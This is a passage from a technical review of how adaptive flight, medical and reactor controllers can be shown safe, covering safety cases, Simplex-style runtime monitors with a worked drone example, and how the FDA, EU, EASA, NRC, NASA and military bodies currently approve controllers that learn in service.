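Continued learning makes the first of these tasks ambiguous. Suppose a pump's sensor reads slightly lower each week. A check against the original data may eventually raise an alarm, but it may also raise one when the user's needs have really changed. If the developer lets the check learn along with the pump, the check may start to classify the faulty readings as normal. A frozen controller at least has a fixed set of training data for comparison.

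Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reported that NRC staff had considered nine ways to deal with the gaps. They preferred guidance suited to particular uses, and ranked new regulations among the least desirable options. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers had difficulty telling whether an application was complete. The NRC's November 2026 account still describes the gap study as a foundation for future work. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated review, found that nuclear plants used AI only for purposes unrelated to safety, so operators may not have faced the hardest cases yet.

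The danger of a failure in an adaptive system depends partly on what the system adapts. Wilkinson and colleagues saw little danger in software that only estimates a number to improve efficiency, if designers can set a safe range for that number. If the estimate leaves a range of, say, 0.8 to 1.2, the system can return to a fixed value of 1.0, as long as the jump does no harm. When the estimate feeds into flight control, the same jump could upset the aircraft. Even an error inside the permitted range may reduce the aircraft's ability to tolerate other disturbances.

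The hardest case is a controller that directly adjusts its own control settings to keep an aircraft flying after severe damage, such as battle damage. Wilkinson and colleagues warned that there may be no safe range for those settings and no backup controller able to take over. Approval might then rest entirely on analysis done before the controller entered service.

Medical devices can have a similar problem that develops more slowly. Turning off an insulin pump prevents an overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes can't safely go without insulin for long. If the pump stops adapting, it has to use either its latest learned rate, which may have caused the trouble, or an older rate that may no longer suit the user. The NSF workshop left open how designers can make systems lose performance gradually when something fails. For a pump, part of the answer may be to give a cautious fixed dose and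 prompt the user to check their glucose, but someone has to choose that dose before the failure.

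## Safety cases: limits, monitors and fallback controllers

No single kind of evidence can show that an adaptive controller is safe, so a safety case has to combine several. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until a particular proof, test or measurement can support each one. Engineers often draw the result as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom, and each assumption beside the claim that relies on it.

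In the worked example on proofs, the claim that the control loop stays stable could rest on three smaller claims:

1. The learned gain stays between 5 and 20. Tests of the code that enforces the limits support this.
2. At any gain in that range, the loop is stable if each actuator lag is below about 65 milliseconds. This follows from a proof.
3. The real lags are 50 milliseconds. This comes from measurements on the actuator.

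Writing the claims down also shows that a fourth is missing. The proof assumes a constant gain, so the case must also claim that the gain changes slowly enough for the proof to hold.

### Three regions of behaviour

Alexander and colleagues sketched such an argument for an uncrewed aircraft with an adaptive controller. They sorted the aircraft's behaviour into three regions: normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. They assumed that conventional control could already provide safe normal flight, and that adaptation is useful mainly because it enlarges the abnormal but safe region. An aircraft with a damaged wing, for example, might fly badly but get home. They also assumed that some damage is beyond any controller, so the unsafe region never disappears.

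This premise suits battle damage better than medicine. An insulin pump that learns its user's needs brings most of its benefit on ordinary days, in the normal region. Alexander and colleagues mention better control as a possible extra benefit, but their core argument allows no increase in risk. Under that argument, better average glucose couldn't make up for more episodes of severely low glucose.

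### York's choices

A developer can argue that an adaptive controller is at least as safe as a conventional one. Wherever the conventional controller is safe, the adaptive one must then behave similarly enough that any difference doesn't affect safety. It must also stay safe in some conditions that the conventional one can't handle. Engineers can check the first requirement by running both controllers on the same inputs. NASA's F-15 would have failed that requirement with its first neural network that learned in flight, because one pilot found the handling in roll much worse with adaptation on. The Space Launch System comes closer to meeting it, because its controller's bounded gain stayed near the normal value for most of the rocket's first launch.

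The alternative is to argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British legal principle, developers keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further outweighs the benefit. This allows some added risk in exchange for a larger benefit, but the developer has to show that nothing simpler would bring the same benefit. The adaptive X-15 would probably have failed this test, because the two X-15s with fixed gains flew well without adaptive control. Under either argument, the evidence about severe damage is likely to be weak. Alexander and colleagues expected that developers could at best simulate damage and argue that the chosen scenarios were credible and hard enough.

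Developers can build limits into the adaptive controller, for instance by capping its learned settings, or add a separate monitor that overrides unsafe commands, as the safety system at PUR-1 could. Built-in limits need no extra equipment, but the safety argument then depends on understanding the adaptive controller. A separate monitor can be much simpler than the controller, but on an aircraft it needs enough authority to take control, so a fault in the monitor could be as dangerous as the faults it guards against. Alexander and colleagues thought that built-in limits might be preferable if that risk made certification too difficult.

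Designers also have to choose whether to detect the change from one region to another. Sensors generally can't measure damage directly, so software has to infer it from the aircraft's motion, quickly enough to act and accurately enough to avoid false alarms. Suppose real damage occurs on one flight in a million and the detector raises a false alarm on one in 10,000. Adaptation would then switch on needlessly about 100 times for every time an aircraft needed it. A controller that adapts all the time doesn't need a detector, but its developer has to show that adaptation is harmless on every ordinary flight.

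In 2007 Alexander and colleagues acknowledged that they had worked these arguments out from first principles. Such patterns usually come from successful safety cases, but none existed for adaptive flight control. They thought it highly unlikely that all their proposals would last. No developer appears to have published a complete case for an adaptive flight controller since, though some may exist, because companies and armed forces seldom publish safety cases. The public work consists mostly of outlines, such as Kurd and colleagues' outline for jet engines, and demonstrations on research systems.

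### How a monitor and fallback controller work

Much of that work relies on a monitor and a fallback controller, a combination often called the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes states that are allowed now from states that are safe. A state is safe only if the fallback controller can keep the system within the allowed states indefinitely from that point. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is still in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't in a safe one because braking can't prevent the crash.

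In each control cycle, the system then works like this:

1. The adaptive controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to by the next cycle.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes to the actuators.
4. If it isn't, the fallback controller takes over.
5. Once the system meets a set condition for release, the adaptive controller gets control back.

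If the monitor's predictions are right, every command that passes the check leads to a state from which the fallback still works, so the system stays in the safe set whatever the adaptive controller has learned. This makes the approach very attractive for adaptive control, because engineers don't have to verify every setting the controller might reach. Even with a monitor, Hobbs and colleagues want some confidence in the main controller.

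Returning control to the adaptive controller needs as much care as switching to the fallback. If the adaptive controller resumes as soon as the state is safe again, it may repeat the command that caused the problem, and control may switch rapidly between the two. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, a 2025 paper, requires the system to be both safe and stable before the main controller resumes. The designer also has to stop or correct the learning while the fallback is active. Otherwise the adaptive controller may adapt as if its own commands had caused the effects of the fallback's commands.

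The best evidence from service comes from a system that monitors human pilots. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried a system that rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a collision with the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

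According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of the F-16's collision avoidance system ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot had said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore measured how long pilots would wait before pulling up, and set the system to act within the last 1.5 seconds in which the aircraft could still recover. The rescue shows that the method works when the aircraft is intact and the designers know how sharply it can pull up.

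### A worked example

Take an invented drone that must stay above a minimum altitude. Let h be its height above that floor in metres and v its rate of descent in metres per second. The fallback controller can slow the descent by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/8 metres to level off. The safe set is therefore:

h ≥ v²/8

At 20 metres per second, the drone needs 50 metres.

The monitor checks every half second. Suppose the drone is 65 metres above the floor, descending at 20 metres per second, and the adaptive controller commands a steeper dive that would add 2 metres per second to the rate of descent every second. Half a second later, the drone would be at 54.75 metres and descending at 21 metres per second. The fallback would then need 55.1 metres to level off, so the monitor rejects the command and switches to the fallback. The drone levels off five seconds later, 15 metres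 above the floor. If the adaptive controller had commanded a constant rate of descent, the drone would have reached 55 metres and needed 50 to level off, so the monitor would have allowed the command.

Now suppose that the sensor readings arrive late. The drone has kept descending in the meantime, and may have been diving more steeply throughout. A cautious monitor has to allow for both:

| Sensor delay (seconds) | Lowest height reading that allows the dive at 20 m/s (metres) | Fastest descent from which it allows the dive at a reading of 100 metres (m/s) |
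|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.4 | 25.4 |
| 0.5 | 81.5 | 22.7 |
| 1 | 98.4 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 134.4 | 15.8 |

If the designer ignored a one-second delay, the monitor would allow the dive at a reading of 66 metres. A drone that had been descending steadily would actually be at 46 metres, too low for the fallback to stop it above the floor.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut, which is to shrink the safe set by the system's fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. A monitor that stores the commands sent during the delay can use a smaller margin, but it depends more heavily on its model of how the drone responds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends setting a response deadline for every condition a monitor checks, because detecting a problem is no use once it is too late to intervene.

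### When damage defeats the monitor

The main difficulty is that damage can make the monitor's model and the fallback controller wrong at the same time. Suppose damage halves the drone's ability to slow its descent. At 20 metres per second, it now needs 100 metres to stop descending, but the monitor still calculates 50. If the monitor switches to the fallback controller 65 metres above the floor, the drone drops 35 metres below the floor.

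The result could even be worse than having no monitor. If the adaptive controller has learned to use the undamaged control surfaces and can slow the descent by 3.5 metres per second every second, it would need only 57 metres to stop descending. A switch at 65 metres would replace a controller that could still save the drone with one that couldn't.

The designer could make the monitor assume from the start that the drone is damaged. An undamaged drone would then have to stop diving at a reading of about 120 metres instead of 65. That might be acceptable for one kind of damage, but allowing for every kind could leave almost no room to fly. Tight limits might also forbid the unusual commands needed to adapt to damage. Kurd and colleagues similarly point out that, for jet engines, unexpected conditions can make fixed safety limits invalid at once.

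*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that returning to an older version of the controller's software can't reverse a mechanical fault. The monitor and the fallback controller may also share sensors, and *Physical AI* (2026) warns that one failure of sensing, modelling or timing can defeat both.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) reply most directly in *RSimplex*, where they add a second monitor that estimates how far the plant's behaviour departs from the model. The system switches to the fallback controller if that estimate passes a threshold, even if the aircraft is still well inside its safe set. The fallback is a robust controller, in one version an L1 adaptive controller, that can handle a range of changes in the plant. They prove that the aircraft then stays within a calculated distance of an ideal model, and they shrink the safe set by that distance.

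Wang and colleagues simulated an aircraft's pitching motion 5,000 times with the same kind of failure, varying the starting state and the time of the failure. The monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of runs. But the proof requires known limits on how far damage can change the controlled system, and a minimum time between failures. It also assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, so it does not cover the F-15's frozen stabilator. The work therefore answers the objection only for changes within known limits.

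The design also reverses the usual roles, because the trusted controller may now be the adaptive one. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2020) go further in *SL1-Simplex*, combining an L1 fallback with a program that learns a new model of a self-driving vehicle while it operates. They demonstrated it on the AutoRally research platform. The fallback is then more likely to work after a change, but someone now has to verify its learning too.

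### Limits on motion, and monitors that adapt

Alexander and colleagues proposed setting limits on the aircraft's motion instead of on each actuator's movement. On the F-15 with its frozen stabilator, a rule that kept the two sides of the tail at similar angles might have blocked the correction that held the aircraft level. A limit on bank angle would have allowed it, though engineers would still have needed a separate limit on structural loads.

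Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, apply this idea to a wheeled robot. They set limits on the robot's distance from its path and its heading error, rather than on what each wheel does. Before the robot is used, they calculate the states from which each of several fallback controllers can recover under different conditions. During use, the monitor builds a safe set from the results that fit the current conditions and chooses among the fallbacks. It can therefore let the main controller run for longer than a single worst-case limit would allow.

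In tests, the method kept the robot safe when the team introduced faults, and it also protected a robot steered by a controller trained to imitate examples. The monitor took at most 4.13 milliseconds to decide, less than a tenth of the control cycle. However, the safe set is calculated only for conditions that engineers analysed beforehand. The same limitation affects damaged aircraft. *Real-time Trajectory Optimization of Impaired Aircraft based on Steady State Manoeuvres* (2024) discusses systems that store the safe flying limits for common failures and look up the closest match. These systems can't cover failures that nobody predicted, and calculating detailed limits in flight takes considerable time.

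A monitor can also change its own limits. Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023) argues that fixed safeguards are too inflexible for changing surroundings. A car's monitor, for example, should assume weaker braking on a wet road. Under this proposal, engineers decide beforehand which rules lead to acceptable risk, and the monitor applies the rule that fits the situation. This is closer to gain scheduling than to learning, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses as gain scheduling.

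Some newer monitors learn from data. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes one that needs no model of how the system moves. It checks whether a robot arm's recorded motion still satisfies a learned safety condition. If it doesn't, the arm stops and its brakes lock. Without the stop, 83 of 180 runs with faults left the safe region. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs.

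This is hard to transfer to an adaptive aircraft because an aircraft can't stop in the air by locking its brakes, and because the monitor depends on the controller it is monitoring. The team retrained the monitor after updating the robot's controller. If a controller changed its settings many times a second, such a monitor might never be up to date.

Like an adaptive controller, a monitor that compares predictions with measurements has trouble telling a changed plant from a faulty sensor. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a poor model or an attack can also cause a mismatch.

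### Safety cases updated in service

If the controller changes after release, the safety case may need to change too. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, built part of the case during development and left software to complete it in service. One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that must take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres without using more than 120 joules. If a sensor slows down or fails, the software looks for a new combination of speed and sensors, checks it against a mathematical model, and adds the result to the case. If it finds no suitable combination within two seconds, the vehicle stops.

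This works because the choices are limited and stopping is safe. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the vehicle's low-level controls work correctly, so the method doesn't show whether a controller that keeps changing its own gains is safe.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) instead keeps a running measure of confidence in each claim. Confidence rises gradually while a safety indicator stays within its limit, and drops promptly after a violation. Herd and Heinemann demonstrated the method in simulation, on software that detects traffic cones around roadworks.

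An adaptive controller's safety case depends heavily on the choice of indicator. In the worked example of parameter drift, confidence in a safety case based on tracking error would have grown right up to the failure. Monitoring the gain k instead would have triggered an alarm when k passed 20, about three minutes in and well before the loop became unstable.

Even a good indicator supports a safety claim only as far as the argument connecting them is sound. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends linking every safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions that keep the evidence valid. For example, a change in operating conditions that isn't dangerous in itself may still invalidate the data that engineers used to set a monitor's threshold. If wear pushed the actuator lag in the opening example past its limit, a safety case with these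 links would show that the claim of stability no longer held at every permitted gain.

Research on these methods is growing, but practical experience is scarce. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) lists earlier proposals and adds a framework in which the safety case develops along with the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites as obstacles the volume of incoming data, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically, and the lack of common standards. *Towards Safe World Models* found little direct evidence that a continuously updated system can be recertified automatically, and warns that successful adaptation doesn't show that the system is still safe after the update.

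The hardest updates are those that relax a limit. Kurd and colleagues use the example of surge, a violent airflow disturbance that can destroy a jet engine. The controller might normally keep a 6.6% margin from surge, but accept 1% to gain more thrust and avoid a collision. Engineers can approve that trade-off in advance because they know both dangers. If software worked out a new trade-off in flight, it would have to determine which danger was worse, and no one would have time to review the result.

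## What regulators accept today

A regulator normally approves a finished product, and the manufacturer needs another approval before changing it significantly. If a controller keeps changing in use, the regulator can instead approve the rule by which it changes and the limits on those changes. The FDA has done this for insulin pumps that learn their users' needs, and NASA did it for the Space Launch System. Civil aviation authorities and nuclear regulators appear to have no established way to do this yet.

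### Medicine: learning within an approved design

The iLet insulin pump keeps revising its estimate of how much insulin its user needs. The FDA cleared the rule that makes these revisions, along with the dose limits, so each revision does not need separate approval. The rule itself does not change as the pump is used. If the manufacturer changes the rule or raises a dose limit, it is changing the device itself, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission.

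A manufacturer can avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the current guidance on plans for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

1. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make.
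2. It describes how it will develop, test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

In a slide presentation, three FDA officials, Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025), gave the example of a system that highlights possible cancers in live images. The plan submitted to the FDA lets the manufacturer make the system faster as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. If retraining makes it 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, the manufacturer can release the new version without another submission. The manufacturer must go back to the FDA to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't include that change.

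A hypothetical plan for an insulin pump might let the manufacturer raise the largest daily change in the learned dose from 5% to 8%, provided that a fixed set of virtual patients spends no more time below 54 mg/dL than before. If the new version failed that test, the manufacturer couldn't loosen the test afterwards and release that version anyway. Ballard Spahr (2025), a US law firm, explains that a change that can't meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria needs a new submission.

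The FDA also limits how far a product can drift through a series of approved changes. Many devices reach the US market by comparison with an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the new device must match the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. A modified version can be used for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

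### Devices that update their own software

Under most change control plans, people at the manufacturer retrain the software, test it and decide whether to release it. The FDA's guidance also covers software that makes the changes automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning". In the December 2024 version, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), the agency says it will consider such plans and suggests that manufacturers limit what automatic updates can do. The updates may be the same for every device or differ between patients, and their frequency may range from once a year to continuous. According to Ballard Spahr, manufacturers must still specify these points under the 2025 version.

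In its coverage of the 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't change over time. Since then, the FDA doesn't appear to have announced that it has authorised a device that retrains its own model in patients' homes. Its clearance of the iLet is consistent with this, because the pump adjusts a few quantities, such as the dose for a usual breakfast, within a fixed algorithm.

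The distinction between an algorithm and its settings is less clear for a neural network. Its weights are settings too, so a manufacturer could describe retraining as adjustment within an approved algorithm. But reviewers can set sensible limits on an insulin dose much more easily than on thousands of weights, because a clinician can judge whether 40 units a day is plausible for a patient and nobody can judge a single weight that way. The number and meaning of the settings therefore probably matter more to safety than whether a manufacturer calls them part of the algorithm.

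Testing is the other obstacle. The FDA recommends testing a retrained model on data not used to train it, generally from different sites. A manufacturer that retrains once a year for all its users can collect such data. A pump that retrains itself for one person has only that person's records, so the retrained model gets its first real test when it sets that person's next dose. Dose limits and monitoring therefore have to provide much of the protection that testing before release would otherwise provide.

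The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust treatment in response to a sensor, including insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia systems. The agency asks manufacturers to find out how much the response to treatment varies between patients and in one patient over time, and to design for the worst cases as well as the normal ones. It also asks them to describe what the device does after detecting a fault, and to show the user which mode it is in.

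A manufacturer that bases its controller on a clinical study has to look for differences between the two. For example, if the doctors in the study changed an infusion once an hour and the controller changes it more often, the manufacturer should consider how the more frequent changes affect the patient. The FDA gives no specific recommendations on machine learning in this guidance and asks manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency. It also notes that brain stimulators and other active implants may raise further issues, such as long-term use. A stimulator that reset its own thresholds would raise both kinds of issue. Neither guidance document is binding, so a manufacturer could propose another way to show that its device is safe.

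### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes from learning after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This principle resembles the FDA's, though the Act doesn't prescribe the same three-part plan. Developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs to later learning, which could happen if a pump learned from records shaped by its own dosing mistakes.

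A medical device that contains AI generally counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it. In Europe, this assessment is done by notified bodies, organisations that governments designate to check products before sale. They also assess devices under medical device law. German notified bodies say they can't certify devices that learn in the field unless the manufacturer ensures that the devices stay within the range it has validated. A pump with capped doses can meet this condition much more easily than a network that can change without limit.

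Under the Act as passed, the requirements for medical devices were to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. A simple adaptive rule might not count as AI under the Act, in which case only medical device law would apply, even though the risk to the patient would be the same.

### Civil aviation: frozen before flight

The AI Act leaves aircraft mainly to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's second guidance paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in operation. A manufacturer could still retrain a network on the ground and submit the result as a change to the aircraft's design, so that every aircraft would fly a version that engineers had tested. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on its first formal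 proposal for making AI in aviation trustworthy.

The FAA's roadmap, which separates "learned" from "learning" AI, is only a plan for developing methods of approval, so developers can't show compliance with it as they can with DO-178C.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for AI in aircraft (ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe), which was still in draft in 2025. The first edition is meant for models trained beforehand and then frozen, and leaves adaptation in service for later work. Developers of adaptive autopilots will therefore still have to negotiate what evidence to produce, even after the authorities recognise the standard and developers of frozen networks have an agreed list.

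Adaptive control isn't banned in civil aircraft. If a design has a novel feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA and EASA can write special conditions for it. The easiest adaptive controller to approve would probably be one with a single adjustable gain kept inside narrow limits, since engineers can test fixed values across the range and calculate how fast the gain may safely change. But such a controller would give the aircraft only a limited ability to cope with severe damage.

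### Nuclear power: principles without acceptance criteria

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published joint principles on AI, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The principles are expressly neither requirements nor guidance, and if one regulator accepts a system, the others don't have to.

The regulators classify AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. They put AI-optimised control and protection algorithms in the most demanding category, where a failure could seriously affect safety and people may not have time to check the output. Either the AI must work properly, or sturdier equipment must handle its failures.

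The first option is hard to demonstrate. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC write that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone can't give much assurance for most AI systems. They add that if a system adapts, earlier confirmation of its performance "can quickly become obsolete". They therefore advise using the simplest technology that will do the job and having conventional equipment limit what the AI can do.

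In an invented example of the second option, a reactor's designer can't estimate how often an adaptive controller will fail, and assumes that it will push the reactor towards danger once a year. If a separate protection system fails to respond once in every 10,000 times it is needed, both will fail together about once in 10,000 years, provided that the failures are independent. If the controller causes trouble ten times a year, the figure is once in 1,000 years, so the quality of the controller matters even with a good protection system. The regulators make a similar point about AI that plans turbine maintenance, which can affect safety indirectly. If it cuts maintenance too far, the turbine may trip more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts extra demand on its safety systems.

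A later exercise by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency came to similar conclusions. According to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, participants suggested tight boundaries to keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on. That would make a frozen controller safer, but it would also rule out using adaptation to handle unfamiliar equipment failures.

### The mock licence review

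The NRC ran a trial to find out what a real review might involve. Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock application, and Sandia National Laboratories worked out how to evaluate it (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025, *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*).

The application was for software that looks for faults in an Argonne test facility's system for purifying sodium, which can serve as a reactor coolant. The software compares sensor readings with a physical model and ranks the likely faults in components and sensors. It advises people but doesn't control anything, so it was a much easier case than an adaptive controller.

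The evaluation had two steps. In the first, reviewers checked whether the application was ready for review, by rating it from 1 to 4 on performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and ease of use. On performance, for example, level 2 meant tests on a broad benchmark, and level 4 meant tests with the actual users and a strong account of the uncertainty. In the second step they examined the system's safety and asked for more information, including:

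- how the developers had divided the data between training and testing
- how accuracy changed with each input, and what happened if they removed a faulty sensor
- how the software decided that a sensor was faulty
- how operators would know that the system needed recalibrating during use

The last question would be the hardest for a controller that learns in service, because it constantly recalibrates itself. Its developer would have to show when learning should stop as well as when it should start.

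Vilim and colleagues concluded that the most accurate model might not make the safest system. They left it to future work to derive the required accuracy from its effect on plant safety. Until someone does that, a reviewer can learn that a model is 95% accurate but not whether 95% is enough. Vilim and colleagues expected to publish a report in early 2026, but it was still a draft in March, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

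### Do nuclear regulators need new rules?

The NRC holds that its existing framework is generally sufficient for AI. In the Nextgov report, Matt Dennis of the NRC called existing safety and engineering principles "a perfect starting point" for companies planning to use AI in the near term. This position is defensible because reactor rules mostly state what a plant must achieve, whatever technology it uses, and the applicant must prove that it does. Detailed rules written before anyone has applied to use a learning controller might also fit the first application badly.

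In September 2025, the NRC's working group ranked "maintain the status quo," reliance on industry AI standards, and new regulations among the less desirable options. Dennis reported that the group preferred several kinds of guidance, from desk guides for staff to a single agency-wide guide on AI, starting with the uses most likely to come up.

Critics think regulators are moving too slowly. In *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece for Fierce Network, Steve Saunders argues that the United States has fallen behind other nuclear countries and that four US reactors already use AI without specific rules. He quotes a former head of the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory who called an analyst's lack of concern "dangerous".

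His examples are less alarming than the headline. At two of the four reactors, AI helps to plan maintenance and fuel use and monitors temperatures in the core. A third is Purdue's small research reactor, where the remote control test had no access to the main control rods. These plants are also still regulated without AI-specific rules, because their licences and the ordinary safety rules apply. But the criticism is right that neither an applicant with an adaptive controller nor the reviewer can look up what evidence would be enough.

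For a new reactor, this gap is more likely to delay approval than to let an unsafe controller through, because the NRC has to be satisfied first. The risk is different at existing plants, because their operators can make some changes without prior approval. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator judges whether a change needs approval, mainly by whether it would add more than a minimal risk or create a new kind of accident.

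In November 2026 the NRC proposed to clarify how this applies to digital upgrades. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the draft removes wording that seemed to stop operators from using the regulation to replace reactor protection systems with digital ones. It also clarifies that the guidance on qualitative assessment is meant to address software faults that could disable several systems at once. The draft concerns digital equipment in general and was still open for comment in early December. An operator would find it hard to argue that a controller that learns in service adds only minimal risk, because nobody can calculate its failure rate. Still, clear guidance would be safer than relying on each operator to recognize this.

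Other work in 2026 has addressed the problem only indirectly. The NRC sought a contractor to study the cybersecurity of AI in reactors for up to $250,000 (Washington Technology, *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants*). It is also building on the 2024 principles with France and Germany, but that project is about software that analyses written reports of events at plants.

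In November 2025, the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) page listed plans to develop the regulatory framework further over the next 12 months. A year later, the NRC had renamed the page *Super Intelligence* (2026), because an executive order in September 2026 told agencies to use that term for AI. The page lists a steering committee, a public workshop and a strategic plan from 2025 as accomplishments, but no new rule or guidance on learning controllers.

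### Space: NASA as operator and judge

NASA commissions its rockets, flies them and decides whether they are safe enough. No outside regulator has to approve their flight software. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators recommended an independent authority over technical requirements, because the shuttle programme had been able to relax them under schedule and cost pressure. Today a programme manager can formally accept a safety risk only if NASA's separate technical authorities agree. If people are at risk, they or their representative must also consent.

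NASA's software engineering requirements, last revised in 2022, call for complete modified condition/decision coverage of safety-critical code, much as DO-178C does. Such code must also start and restart in a known safe state. This is simple for the Space Launch System, whose adaptive gains return to 1 when there is nothing to correct. It would be harder for a controller that had spent weeks learning to fly a damaged spacecraft, because restarting with its original settings might be dangerous.

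Code coverage couldn't show that the rocket would stay stable while the controller's gains changed. NASA accepted the adaptive controller after also analysing its stability, simulating extreme cases, flying it on an F/A-18 and reviewing the design for two years. This is probably the best public example of an agency approving adaptation in a safety-critical flight system. But NASA approved one design for a small number of closely watched launches, whereas a civil authority would be approving an airliner for decades of use by many airlines, with passengers who know nothing about the controller.

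### Defence: who accepts the risk

The US armed forces approve their own aircraft and weapons. Under the military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, the greater the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but the service's senior acquisition official must accept a high one. User representatives must also agree to serious and high risks. The people who decide understand the military need, but they may also be under pressure to field the system.

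The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing. If a weapon's operating state changes after its initial operational tests, for instance through machine learning, the directive requires new tests to show that the weapon's safety features still work. This makes sense for a network that engineers retrain between missions, as they did with the X-62A's software agents.

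Testers couldn't apply the same requirement literally to a controller like the F-15's, which adjusted its weights 80 times a second. They would have to test the learning rule and its limits instead, and repeat the tests only if engineers changed either. The military has accepted adaptation in service at least once, in the autopilot on Boeing's guided bombs, but the evidence behind that decision isn't public. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a controller that keeps an army truck from tipping over would go through ordinary safety approval.

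The UK Ministry of Defence's main policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and calls for testing and assurance throughout a system's life. For military aircraft, a named senior officer, called a duty holder, is personally accountable for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The Military Aviation Authority, part of the ministry but separate from the operating commands, sets the rules and checks compliance. A duty holder who approved an adaptive controller would have to explain why a fixed one would not have been good enough.

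### The fields compared

| Field | Change allowed after approval | Evidence required | Who decides | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, US | Learning within cleared limits, and software changes listed in a plan | Simulation and usually clinical trials, with tests set in advance for planned changes | The FDA, then the manufacturer for changes that follow the plan | Reports of harm, and any monitoring in the plan |
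| Medicine, EU | Changes documented at the first assessment | Technical and clinical evidence that the device stays within its validated range | Usually a notified body | Surveillance by the manufacturer, and incident reports to national authorities |
| Civil aviation | New frozen versions, with learning in flight only by special arrangement | Software assurance, analysis and flight tests | EASA or the FAA | Defect reports, and orders to correct unsafe designs |
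| Nuclear power, US | Changes within the licence, with no established route for learning in service | Safety analysis and testing, with no agreed criteria for learning controllers | The NRC, or the plant operator for changes that don't need prior approval | Periodic tests and inspections |
| Space, NASA | Adaptation within reviewed limits | Stability analysis, simulation, software tests and flight tests | The programme manager, with the agreement of the technical authorities | Review of data after each flight |
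| Defence, US and UK | Case by case, with new tests after learning changes a US weapon | Realistic tests and a safety assessment | An official or officer whose rank depends on the risk | The armed forces' own records, often secret |

Regulators in one field can also use evidence accepted in another. In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that lets its reviewers draw directly on earlier authorisations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The rule isn't about AI, and a commercial reactor still needs an NRC licence. But if a demonstration reactor at a military base used a learning controller, the evidence behind its authorisation could become part of a commercial application. The NRC would then have to decide whether a risk the Department of War had accepted for its own base was also acceptable for a reactor near a town.
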